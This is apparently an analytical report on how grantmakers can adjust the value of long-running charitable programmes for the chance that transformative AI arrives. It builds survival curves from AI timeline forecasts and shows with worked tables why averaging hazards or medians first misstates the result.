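Much larger errors come from extending a curve beyond the last year a forecaster mentioned. Suppose someone in December 2026 gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and says nothing about later years. Extending the survival curve at a constant hazard halves it every year, to 25% at the end of 2028, 6% at the end of 2030 and about 2% at the end of 2032.

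The grantmaker should ask whether the forecaster is 98% sure that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of 2032. Many people who give a 50% chance of arrival in 2027 would say no. Their 50% usually reflects a strong suspicion that current methods are nearly enough, along with some doubt, and that doubt will look better founded if 2027 and 2028 pass without arrival. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but tells readers to prepare for its not arriving then, because small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

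The forecaster's doubts can go into the curve directly. Suppose they give:

- 60% to a world where current methods work, with a five-in-six chance of arrival each year.
- 30% to a world where something important is missing, with a 4% chance each year.
- 10% to a world where AI does not arrive this century.

The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is still about 50%, but the later years look completely different.

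| End of year | Survival with constant hazard | Survival with the three worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 49% |
| 2028 | 25% | 39% |
| 2030 | 6% | 36% |
| 2032 | 2% | 33% |
| 2035 | 0.2% | 31% |
| 2050 | Almost zero | 21% |

If arrival ends the benefit at once, a dollar of extra earnings at the end of 2035 counts for 0.2 cents under the constant hazard and 31 cents under the three worlds. The weights on the three worlds are invented, and another forecaster might reasonably put only 10% of the weight outside the first world, but the dollar would still count for far more than 0.2 cents.

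The probability that transformative AI does not arrive this century is worth asking about separately, because people who work on AI may never have been asked for it. The median expert on the panel puts it at 20%. For a programme whose benefits stop in 2050, AI arriving in 2090 is no different from AI never arriving, so the exact figure matters less than having some probability left over.

Forecasts that assume no slowdown must also be adjusted for the chance of one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and the grantmaker thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then. The arrival curve's figure for that date is 75% of 50%, or 37.5%. This adjustment matters here because Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for a pause.

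### From the forecast event to transformative AI

At this point the curve shows when the event each forecaster had in mind might arrive. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI with a given ability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when society measurably changes. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

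If AI automates AI research, the next steps might come quickly. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to soon produce much more capable AI, and Lifland and colleagues think both could arrive in 2027. Legg puts a longer gap, three to six years, between minimal AGI and full AGI, which would also be capable of rare human achievements such as devising new scientific theories.

Changing the economy could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues point out that American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. But software spreads faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Capable AI might also help companies adopt it.

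Some experts doubt that very capable AI would cause explosive growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, advanced economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. A grantmaker whose nullifying event is growth that fast can't assume that AGI will cause it.

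To allow for all this, let F_m(t) be the arrival curve for the milestone in the forecast, and let g be the gap in years between the milestone and transformative AI. Then

F(t) = c × Σ Pr(g) × F_m(t − g)

The sum runs over the possible gaps, and c is the probability that the milestone leads to transformative AI at all.

Suppose the milestone follows the three-worlds curve, c is 100%, and the gap is two years with 30% probability, five years with 40% and ten years with 30%. To find the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2035, the grantmaker looks up the milestone curve at the end of 2033, 2030 and 2025, where it is 67%, 64% and zero. The probability is therefore 0.3 × 67% + 0.4 × 64%, or 46%. The milestone has a 69% chance of arriving by then, so adding the gap raises the value of a dollar in that year from 31 to 54 cents.

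The transfer lag, L, begins when the gap ends. Suppose AI can do any desk job in 2028, transforms rich countries in 2033 and changes the lives of maize farmers in Niger in 2041. The gap is five years and L is eight. A grantmaker who uses the curve for desk-job AI without adjusting it should set L to 13 years. Both adjusting the curve and setting L to 13 would count the five years twice, and so count the farmers' benefit until 2046 instead of 2041.

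Any doubt that the milestone will lead to transformative AI likewise belongs only in c, not in q.

Benefits that end at an earlier milestone, such as pay from call-centre work, need no adjustment, because using the later curve for transformative AI would overstate them. For catastrophe, the relevant event may be when humans can no longer change the outcome, which could come before any boom.

### Updating as the years pass

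If time passes and AI has not arrived, the old curve is too pessimistic about the remaining years. To correct it, divide S(t) by S(now), which gives the new survival probability for year t. On this report's invented curve, survival was 70% at the end of 2030 and 45% at the end of 2035. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, a dollar at the end of 2035 counts for 45/70, or 64 cents, instead of 45 cents.

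This division applies to the curve for AI's arrival, before q and L are included, because the grantmaker has observed that AI has not arrived. If q is 50% and L is zero, the dollar then counts for 82 cents. Dividing the benefit's own survival probabilities instead gives 85 cents, which is slightly too high because some of the surviving benefits are in worlds where AI did arrive.

The sum also helps check a forecaster's probabilities for later years. Under the constant hazard, the chance of arrival in the coming year stays at 50% for as long as transformative AI has not arrived. Under the three worlds, the chance is 51% for 2027 and falls to 19% for 2028 if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2027. A forecaster who would still say 40% for 2028 in that case needs a different curve.

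Dividing by S(now) accounts only for the fact that AGI has not yet arrived. Other evidence since the forecast can offset that adjustment. Losey (2023, *Shane Legg's Vision*) reported that Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Legg was still giving 50% about two years later. With a constant hazard until the end of 2028, two years without AGI should have lowered the figure to 34%. Keeping it at 50% makes sense if Legg had always put most of the probability late in the period, or if progress in those two years was faster than he expected.

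### How far to trust the forecasters

**Track record.** Most forecasters have underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

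The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Each of those problems carries a million-dollar reward. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, reports that AI seems to have solved a problem on that scale in September 2026.

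The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the project's scenario with measurable results and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and Todd reports 70–90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but their scenario was still more accurate than the forecasts of most people who thought it absurd.

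These results are a reason to shift the curves for AI abilities earlier for forecasters who expect slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about the gap between those abilities and a transformed economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, although AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

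AGI has not arrived, so there is also no record of anyone forecasting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency for forecasters to place it 15–25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2023 survey's median was 24 years away, and so is the conditional median of the 2026 panel. On Metaculus, however, the median fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026.

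People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to become AI forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked for the probability that AI progress would accelerate enough to fit as much progress into two years as occurred from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting specialist gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Selection could explain the difference, but so could the specialists' greater knowledge, and superforecasters have predicted recent AI progress less accurately. On the 2026 panel, however, the superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

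No group of forecasters is obviously neutral. Metaculus attracts people interested in technology, and Sarma and colleagues warn that people with money in AI could move prices on prediction markets with few traders. The sensible response is to build separate curves from groups selected in different ways, compute the programme's value under each, and only then decide how to weight them.

**Sudden revisions.** In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of AI better than top experts by the end of 2027 at the time, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Three months later, the group's range was 35–65%.

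The main cause was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that most of the speed-up came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by November.

Such a jump might mean that the forecasters are good at learning or that their model was poor. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. Most of the group's new estimates share a weakness because they extend recent trends by a year or so, and a trend that has only just sped up is hard to measure.

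Kokotajlo's median has moved a long way before. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts it at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 at the end of 2022, for slightly different events. It then moved later. By the winter of 2025–26, his median for an earlier milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. In a discussion of that update, another forecaster gave medians, then corrected them and said their views weren't very stable on reflection.

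Forecasts that change often can still be useful, but a curve built from them should show its date. The grantmaker should rerun the calculation when the forecasts change and be wary of any decision that the forecasts from three months earlier would have reversed.

**Interest rates.** Some economists argue that investors, who have money at stake, don't expect transformative AI soon. If people thought they would soon be much richer, or dead, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them higher returns. With Freeman and Groom's parameters, someone certain of 30% growth a year would save only for a real return of at least 38% (0.5% + 1.25 × 30%), which is far more than long-term government bonds pay.

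The size of the difference is good evidence that the typical investor isn't *certain* of an early boom. It is much weaker evidence against a 30% chance of one, and investors may have given the question little thought. Trading also can't easily correct bond prices, because a trader who bets on extinction can't collect, and one who bets on a boom gets paid when extra money is worth much less. The finding that yields fell around major AI releases makes bond prices even harder to interpret.

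Private bets have a similar problem. A commenter on a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, and suggested that people who expect AI soon should borrow from banks while the terms are good and then take the bet. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for anyone certain that doom or utopia would soon follow AGI. Market prices are therefore a reason to leave some probability on late arrival, but they can't provide the quantiles for a curve.

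## Computing the share of value that survives

Once a grantmaker has an arrival curve, and a q and an L for each benefit, computing the persistence multiplier, M, is mostly bookkeeping.

### The formula

The survival curve for one benefit is

S(t) = [1 − q × F(t − L)] × R(t)

The term in square brackets is the probability that AI has not ended the benefit, as before. F(t − L) is the probability that AI arrived at least L years before year t, so it is zero for the first L years. The new factor, R(t), is the probability that nothing else, such as a war or the repeal of a law, has ended the benefit.

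The multiplier is then

M = Σ b(t) × S(t) / Σ b(t) × R(t)

R(t) is in both sums so that M measures the loss from AI alone. *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates* (Joshi, 2022), by the charity analysts SoGive, tallies the events that could undo a deworming programme and estimates their combined risk at 2.3% a year, or 2.2% without AI. If R(t) falls by 2.2% a year, M is 0.57 for a benefit that would run for 20 years from today but ends when AI arrives, assuming AI has a constant hazard and a median arrival time of ten years. Leaving R(t) out of the bottom sum gives 0.46, which wrongly counts losses from pandemics and wars as losses from AI.

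If AI could end the benefit by several routes, each with its own q and L, the bracket becomes

1 − q₁F(t − L₁) − q₂F(t − L₂) − q₃F(t − L₃)

Suppose a catastrophe has a q of 10% and no lag, and a boom that reaches poor farmers has a q of 40% and a lag of ten years. If F is 50% in year 10 and 75% in year 20, the bracket in year 20 is 1 − (0.10 × 0.75) − (0.40 × 0.50), or 72.5%. We can add the two terms because each possible future falls under only one route.

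The formula assumes that q is the same whenever AI arrives, and that AI's arrival is independent of the remaining risks. A grantmaker may want to relax both assumptions. Someone who thinks an early arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe can give each arrival year its own q, multiply it by the probability of arrival in that year, and subtract the running total of these products from 1. Independence can fail because, for example, a war that destroyed chip factories would delay AI and might also end the programme. In futures without such a war, AI would therefore come a little sooner than in the overall arrival curve. A grantmaker can correct for this by using an arrival curve conditional on the other risks not having happened.

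### One row per year

Take a programme worth one unit a year for 20 years. To keep the arithmetic visible, set q to 1, L to zero and R(t) to 1 throughout, and ignore ordinary discounting. AI has a constant hazard with a median of ten years, so the probability that it has not arrived halves every decade:

S(t) = 2^(−t/10)

The hazard is ln 2 / 10, or 6.93% a year. In a spreadsheet, each year gets a row, and t is the middle of that year.

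| Year | t | F(t − L) | 1 − q × F(t − L) | R(t) | b(t) × R(t) | b(t) × S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.966 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.099 | 0.901 | 1 | 1 | 0.901 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 1 | 1 | 0.518 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 19.5 | 0.741 | 0.259 | 1 | 1 | 0.259 |
| Sum | | | | | 20 | 10.82 |

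M is 10.82 / 20, or 0.54. Two-thirds of the surviving value comes from the first ten years.

Suppose the programme costs the same today but its 20 years of benefits start only in year 10, as they might if it helps children who will earn more as adults. The benefit column is zero for the first 10 rows and one for the next 20. The last column sums to 5.41, and M is 0.27.

Readers can check both answers by hand. The area under the survival curve over the first 20 years is (1 − 2^(−2)) / 0.0693, or 10.82. The delayed programme's area has the same shape but is half as high at every point, because ten more years have passed.

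Using mid-year rows instead of year-end rows raises the share kept by the programme that starts now slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54. HM Treasury's published discount factors also have one row per year, but they are for the end of the year. Mid-year rows suit a benefit that arrives steadily through the year. If it arrives in a lump each December, year-end rows are a better fit.

Ordinary discounting also changes M, because it puts more weight on early years, when AI is less likely to have arrived. At 3% a year, M for the programme that starts now rises from 0.54 to 0.58. A grantmaker who has a discounted estimate of a programme's value should therefore multiply it by an M calculated from the same discounted benefits.

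### Why the median is not enough

Very different arrival curves can share a median of ten years, and the delayed programme's M depends heavily on which of them is right.

If AI is certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the delayed programme loses all its value. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, the median is still ten years. The probability that AI has not yet arrived then falls in a straight line from 50% in year 10 to zero in year 20, so the programme keeps 2.5 of its 20 units of value, a share of 0.125. Under the constant hazard, the share is 0.27.

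A curve with a longer tail leaves more of the value intact. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, because it leaves a real chance that the median is wrong by a factor of ten. The essay's example has a 50% chance of arrival within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. Dividing both waiting times by three gives a median of ten years, and the delayed programme then keeps 0.33 of its value.

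| Arrival curve with a median of ten years | Arrived by year 20 | Arrived by year 30 | M if benefits start now | M if benefits start in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain in year 10 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uniform over 20 years | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Constant hazard | 75% | 88% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Log-normal | 69% | 78% | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The choice of curve barely changes the share of value that survives for the programme that starts now. Most of its surviving value comes before the median date, and the four curves differ much more after that date than before it.

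The delayed programme's M is the probability that AI has not arrived by year 10, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives if it hasn't. A median of ten years sets the probability at 50%, but the surviving share depends on the shape of the forecast. That share is zero if AI is certain to arrive in year 10, 25% for the uniform curve, 54% for the constant hazard and 65% for the log-normal.

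That 54% equals the M of the programme that starts now, which only a constant hazard guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that only a constant hazard gives a memoryless survival curve, where the chance of surviving another ten years is the same however long one has already waited. Few forecasters would assume a constant hazard for AI.

The median still sets limits on M. Any curve with a median of ten years has a survival probability of 50% or less after year 10, so the delayed programme can keep at most half its value. By the same reasoning, M for the programme that starts now is between 0.25 and 0.75. If a grant is worth funding even at the bottom of its range, or not worth funding even at the top, the grantmaker can decide from the median alone.

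Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict precisely when AI will transform the world. A grantmaker who accepts this but still plans around the median date is using the first row of the table, the only one that treats the date as certain.

### Adding a percentage to the discount rate

Most evaluators already have a discount rate in their models, and adding a few points to it for AI takes a minute. In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI), the writer turns a median of 18 years into a constant yearly probability, x, by solving

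(1 − x)^18 = 0.5

which gives 3.8%. A median of ten years gives 6.7%. This is the same hazard as the 6.93% above, which is slightly higher because it accrues continuously. Anyone who discounts by dividing by (1 + r) each year needs an r of 7.2%, since dividing by 1.072 is the same as multiplying by 0.933.

The shortcut is exact in one case modeled in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), where families care about their descendants as much as themselves and face a constant yearly risk of human extinction. If births exactly replace deaths and the families have no other reason to be impatient, their discount rate equals the extinction risk. The equivalent conditions for a grant are a constant hazard, a q of 1 and no lag.

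The shortcut is also good enough for fast interventions, because they keep between 97% and 100% of their value under all four curves in the table. For a longer programme, it works acceptably if the hazard stays roughly flat over the years that matter and AI would end nearly all of the benefit soon after arriving.

If there is a transfer lag, meaning that AI takes time to reach the people a programme serves, a single addition to the discount rate no longer works for every programme. With the same constant hazard, a median of ten years and a lag of ten years, the programme that starts now loses nothing in its first decade and keeps 0.86 of its value, while the delayed programme keeps 0.54. An evaluator would have to add 1.5 percentage points to the discount rate to reproduce the first result and 3.2 to reproduce the second, even though the AI forecast is the same for both.

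A hazard that falls over time causes similar trouble. *Why wait?* (2026), a study of decisions about when to take a reward, shows that a wide spread of possible hazards makes the effective discount rate fall as the delay grows. In one version, survival is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + ht)

where h is the average of the possible hazards. With h at 10% a year, the median is ten years. The effective hazard starts at 10%, falls to 5% by year 10 and is 2.5% by year 30. The delayed programme keeps 0.35, against 0.27 with the constant rate.

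HM Treasury lowers its discount rate for distant years because the rate's future parameters are uncertain, but the first reduction comes after year 30. A forecaster whose median arrival time for transformative AI is ten years away may place most of the probability of arrival before that reduction begins.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* acknowledges that a proper model would probably have to drop the constant rate and track the probability that the world has not seen a "major change" by each year. A spreadsheet column can do that, so using a constant rate saves little work. It is most useful as a rough check on whether AI matters enough to a grant to justify the year-by-year calculation.

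### Events that happen once

When an event might leave a benefit untouched, the obvious adjustment is to scale down its yearly risk. Joshi multiplies that risk by a "relevance probability", the probability that the event would affect the programme if it happened. He puts the yearly chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at about 2% and its relevance at 50%, so pandemics add 1% a year to the discount rate. For nuclear exchanges, he multiplies 1.1% by 50% to get about 0.5%. He calls both relevance figures fairly arbitrary, but the multiplication is sound for events that can happen repeatedly.

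An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on probability gives the reason. Suppose events arrive at random at a steady average rate λ, and each is followed by a coin toss that comes up heads with probability q. The heads also arrive at random, at a steady average rate of λ × q. For Joshi, heads means the pandemic undoes the deworming. A programme that survives a pandemic in 2030 is still exposed to the next one, which has its own toss.

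Transformative AI arrives once, so there is only one toss. If AI arrives in 2032 and the benefit continues, the danger has passed.

An example with 800 imagined worlds illustrates the difference. It assumes a constant hazard, a median AI arrival time of ten years and a 50% chance (q) that AI ends the benefit when it arrives. By year 10, AI has arrived in 400 worlds and ended the benefit in 200 of them. The benefit survives in 600 worlds, but only the 400 without AI are still at risk. Halving the yearly hazard treats all 600 as at risk, including the 200 where AI has already arrived without ending the benefit.

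| Year | Worlds still waiting for AI | Worlds where AI came and the benefit continued | Benefit survives, correct formula | Benefit survives, halved hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 566 |
| 20 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 400 |
| 30 | 100 | 350 | 450 | 283 |

For the delayed programme, the correct survival curve is

S(t) = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−t/10)

The average of 2^(−t/10) from year 10 to year 30 is 0.27, as computed earlier. M is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.64.

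The slip halves the hazard from 6.93% to 3.47% a year, which doubles the median to 20 years:

S(t) = 2^(−t/20)

Its average from year 10 to year 30 is (2^(−0.5) − 2^(−1.5)) / ln 2 ≈ 0.354 / 0.693 ≈ 0.51. The slip removes a fifth of the programme's remaining value.

Whatever the arrival curve, scaling the hazard by a q between 0 and 1 always understates the survival probability once AI has some chance of having arrived. The error grows with time. By year 100, the correct survival probability has levelled off at 50%, while scaling the hazard gives 3%.

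Joshi doesn't make this mistake. His line for AI is 0.1% a year, converted from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a century, and extinction needs no relevance probability. The mistake would barely matter at that rate anyway, since with a q of 50% the two formulas would differ by about 0.01 percentage points after 30 years. It matters much more when someone copies the method from the pandemic line and applies it to an event with a 50% chance of happening within a decade.

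Medical statisticians use the correct formula for diseases that treatment sometimes cures. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) sets it out as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

where 1 − p is the share of patients who are cured and Sᵤ(t) is the survival curve of the rest. Replace p with q and Sᵤ(t) with 1 − F(t), and this is the AI formula with no lag. The curve levels off above zero because some patients will never have the event. Doctors can't observe directly which patients those are, just as a grantmaker can't know in advance whether AI would spare a particular benefit.

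Bond investors have needed both formulas. *Understanding the Role of Recovery in Default Risk Models* (Bakshi, Madan and Zhang, 2001) compares assumptions about how much investors recover when a company defaults. If they recover half of the bond's market value just before the default, halving the hazard is correct, because that price already reflects the risk of default in later years. If they recover half the value of a safe government bond, the one-off formula is correct, because that half carries no further default risk. In the paper's sample of medium-grade corporate bonds, the safe-bond assumption predicted prices better.

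The calculation depends on whether a benefit that survives one event could still be ended by the next event of the same kind. If it could, the calculation scales the hazard; otherwise, it uses 1 − qF.

Repeatable events can also be miscalculated, because the coin tosses in the MIT lecture must be independent of one another. If Joshi's 50% means that about half of pandemics are bad enough to undo deworming, their effects are roughly independent. If it means that he doesn't know whether pandemics of that size undo deworming at all, the first one settles the question for the rest, and the one-off formula applies. The yearly risk is small, so the two readings give similar results. After 30 years with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, the benefit has a 74% chance of surviving on the first reading and 77% on the second.

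### When the existing rate already includes AI

Many discount rates include an allowance for upheaval, such as the 1.4% a year that GiveWell has used. If part of that allowance was meant to cover AI, applying the survival curve as well discounts the programme twice for AI. Avoiding this means taking the AI part out of the discount rate before applying the survival curve, and leaving the rest in as R(t).

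That requires knowing what the allowance was for, which can be hard to find out. Freeman and Groom trace the history of the 1% allowance for catastrophic risk in the UK's discount rate. In 2003, the guidance described it as covering events that would wipe out or radically alter a project's returns, such as technological advances that made the project obsolete. The 2018 version still mentioned rapid technological advances. By February 2026, the description no longer mentioned technology but still included natural disasters, and the figure was still 1%. The 1% originally rested on four studies, three of which measured ordinary people's risk of dying.

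An official using that 1% could reasonably have thought in 2018 that it covered AI, and in early 2026 that it didn't. In their review, Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it instead as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the wider economy. Such a premium includes no allowance for AI that would need to be subtracted.

Suppose a published estimate for the delayed programme includes an allowance of 1% a year, all of it for AI. The allowance cuts the programme's value to 82% of what it would be without AI. According to the survival curve, the figure should be 27%, so the grantmaker should multiply the published estimate by 0.27 / 0.82, or 0.33. Someone who thought the allowance covered other risks would compute an M of 0.28 and end up with 23% instead of 27%. If nobody knows what the 1% was for, the grantmaker can try both 0.28 and 0.33 and see whether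 the choice changes the decision.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* handles the overlap by judgement. It subtracts GiveWell's 1.4% from the 3.8% for AI, leaving 2.4 percentage points to add, then rounds up to 3 on the assumption that much of the 1.4% was for other things. The model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* avoids this guess by taking AGI timelines and a discount rate for everything except AGI as separate inputs. Separate inputs would also be better in a new spreadsheet, because the AI column will need updating far more often than the rest.

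## Carrying uncertainty about the date through the calculation

A grantmaker who has read the forecasts will usually take several arrival curves seriously. Suppose one adviser's curve has a median of three years and another's has a median of 30, both with a constant hazard, and the grantmaker cannot tell which adviser is right. The grantmaker should compute M under each curve, then average the results, weighting each by the probability they give to that curve being right.

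The same programme as before is worth one unit a year for 20 years, with a q of 1 and no lag. If the benefits start now, M is 0.21 under the three-year median and 0.80 under the 30-year median. With equal credence in each, the average is 0.51. If the benefits start in year 10, the two values are 0.02 and 0.64, and the average is 0.33.

The table compares the correct method with three shortcuts that each choose a single date or hazard and then do the calculation once.

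| Method | Median arrival time used | M if benefits start now | M if benefits start in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two values of M (correct) | – | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Take the median of the combined curve | 7.8 years | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Average the two hazards | 5.5 years | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Average the two medians | 16.5 years | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The combined curve in the second row averages the two arrival curves year by year and reaches 50% after 7.8 years. The error comes from replacing this curve with a constant hazard that has the same median, which removes most of the long tail. Computing M directly from the combined curve gives 0.33, the same as averaging the two forecasters' separate values of M, because M is a weighted sum of survival probabilities. A spreadsheet therefore needs only one extra column per forecaster and one for their average, as long as the benefits, q and L are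 the same under every curve.

Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on broad timelines, argues that most people should spread their credence in this way. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about the date, and anyone who adopts one view must assume that people with other views understand the question less well. Ord thinks a simple mixture of three experts' curves would be a reasonable start. A single forecaster's curve can also be very wide. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that his median was 2038 but that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

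### Why averaging first goes wrong

A given rise in the hazard reduces M more when the hazard is low. For the delayed programme, raising the hazard from 2.3% to 12.7% a year cuts M from 0.64 to 0.10. Raising it by the same amount again, to 23.1%, cuts M only to 0.02, because M is already small.

The two advisers' hazards are 2.3% and 23.1%, and their average is 12.7%. A grantmaker who uses that average will overestimate M by 0.08 if the adviser with the higher hazard is right and underestimate it by 0.53 if the other is. Since the two errors are equally likely, the grantmaker will underestimate M by about 0.2 on average.

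The general rule is Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, so that a straight line joining two points on the graph never passes below it. For any convex function f and any uncertain quantity h,

E[f(h)] ≥ f(E[h])

Here f(h) is e^(−ht), the probability that AI has not arrived by year t if the hazard is h. Its second derivative, t² × e^(−ht), is positive for every t above zero, so the function is convex. Averaging the hazards first therefore always gives too low a survival probability, unless the hazards are all the same. When they differ only slightly,

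E[e^(−ht)] ≈ e^(−h̄t) × (1 + ½ × t² × Var(h))

where h̄ is the average hazard and Var(h) is its variance. The proportional error grows with the square of the wait, which is why averaging the hazards costs the delayed programme more than two-thirds of its M and the programme that starts now less than a third.

An essay on ordinary discounting, *Uncertain about how much to discount the future*, concludes that ignoring uncertainty always leads to an underestimate of present value. That holds when the uncertain number is a rate, but it can fail when the number is a date. The probability of surviving to year t is 2^(−t/m), where m is the median, and this curves upwards as a function of m only while m is less than about a third of t. Averaging medians of three and 30 years overstates M, whereas averaging medians of one and five years understates the chance of surviving to year 20, giving 1% instead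 of 3%.

*Enough about AI timelines* describes a cruder mistake, in which some people treat the median date as a deadline and assume that work finished after it won't count. Ord similarly nearly gave up on writing another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect and he thought there wasn't time. But he gives only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

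### Designing for the long-timeline case

About 97% of the delayed programme's surviving value comes from the 30-year curve. With only 10% credence in that curve, M falls to 0.08, but the curve still accounts for 77% of it. Credence in the curve therefore largely determines whether the programme is worth funding, but even when credence is low, the programme's design should depend mostly on the long-timeline case.

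Suppose the programme improves schooling for children who will start work in ten years. A general curriculum would raise their earnings by one unit a year for 20 years. A specialised one would raise them by 1.5 units a year, but only for ten years, because the skills would then be out of date.

| Arrival curve | General curriculum | Specialised curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 3 years | 0.4 units | 0.6 units |
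| Median of 30 years | 12.7 units | 10.6 units |
| Average of the two | 6.6 units | 5.6 units |
| Constant hazard with a median of 7.8 years | 3.8 units | 4.1 units |

The general curriculum is better. A charity that planned around the 7.8-year median would choose the specialised one, gaining 0.2 units if AI comes early and losing 2.1 if it comes late.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, drew a similar conclusion about climate policy. When the right discount rate is uncertain, the best policy leans towards what would suit a low rate, because the low-rate case accounts for more of the policy's discounted value.

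Plans for late arrival still need to account for a world that may differ from today's. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a different geopolitical order and double-digit unemployment, all before AI becomes transformative by his definition. A curriculum built around the jobs advertised in 2026 could therefore fail if transformative AI arrives late, too.

The 97% figure also assumes that AI's arrival is certain to end the benefit. If q is 50% under both curves, the long-timeline case accounts for only 62% of the surviving value, and much of the rest comes from worlds where AI has already arrived. The charity should then also ask which curriculum would be more useful after AI arrives.

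### Declining discount rates

Economists studied the same problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Weitzman imagined several scenarios, each with its own future interest rate, and looked for the certainty-equivalent rate, the single rate that gives the same present value as all of them together. To find it, he averaged the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar) instead of the rates.

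With hazards in place of interest rates, Weitzman's formula for the certainty-equivalent hazard is

H(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) × hⱼ, where wⱼ(t) = pⱼ × Sⱼ(t) / Σ pᵢ × Sᵢ(t)

Here pⱼ is the credence in curve j, hⱼ is its hazard and Sⱼ(t) is its survival probability. At the start, the weights are the credences. As t grows, the curves with high hazards lose weight faster, and H(t) falls towards the lowest hazard of any curve. If each hazard is constant, H(t) falls at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the hazards, so it falls fastest when the hazards that still carry weight differ most.

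For AI, each weight is the credence we should give the curve if year t comes and AI has not arrived.

| Year | Credence in the 3-year median if AI has not arrived | Certainty-equivalent hazard | Probability that AI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | 7.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 4.6% | 45% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 32% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 25% |

Lecture slides by the economist Christian Gollier illustrate a well-known puzzle about Weitzman's result with an interest rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Someone who promises to repay a dollar in 200 years can borrow an average of seven cents today, which implies a rate of 1.35%. But someone who invests a dollar for 200 years ends up, on average, with an amount that implies a rate of 4.64%. As the horizon lengthens, the certainty-equivalent rate falls in the first calculation and rises in the second.

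The puzzle does not arise for AI arrival, because the average of the survival curves is the probability that AI has not arrived by a given year, and there is only one way to calculate it.

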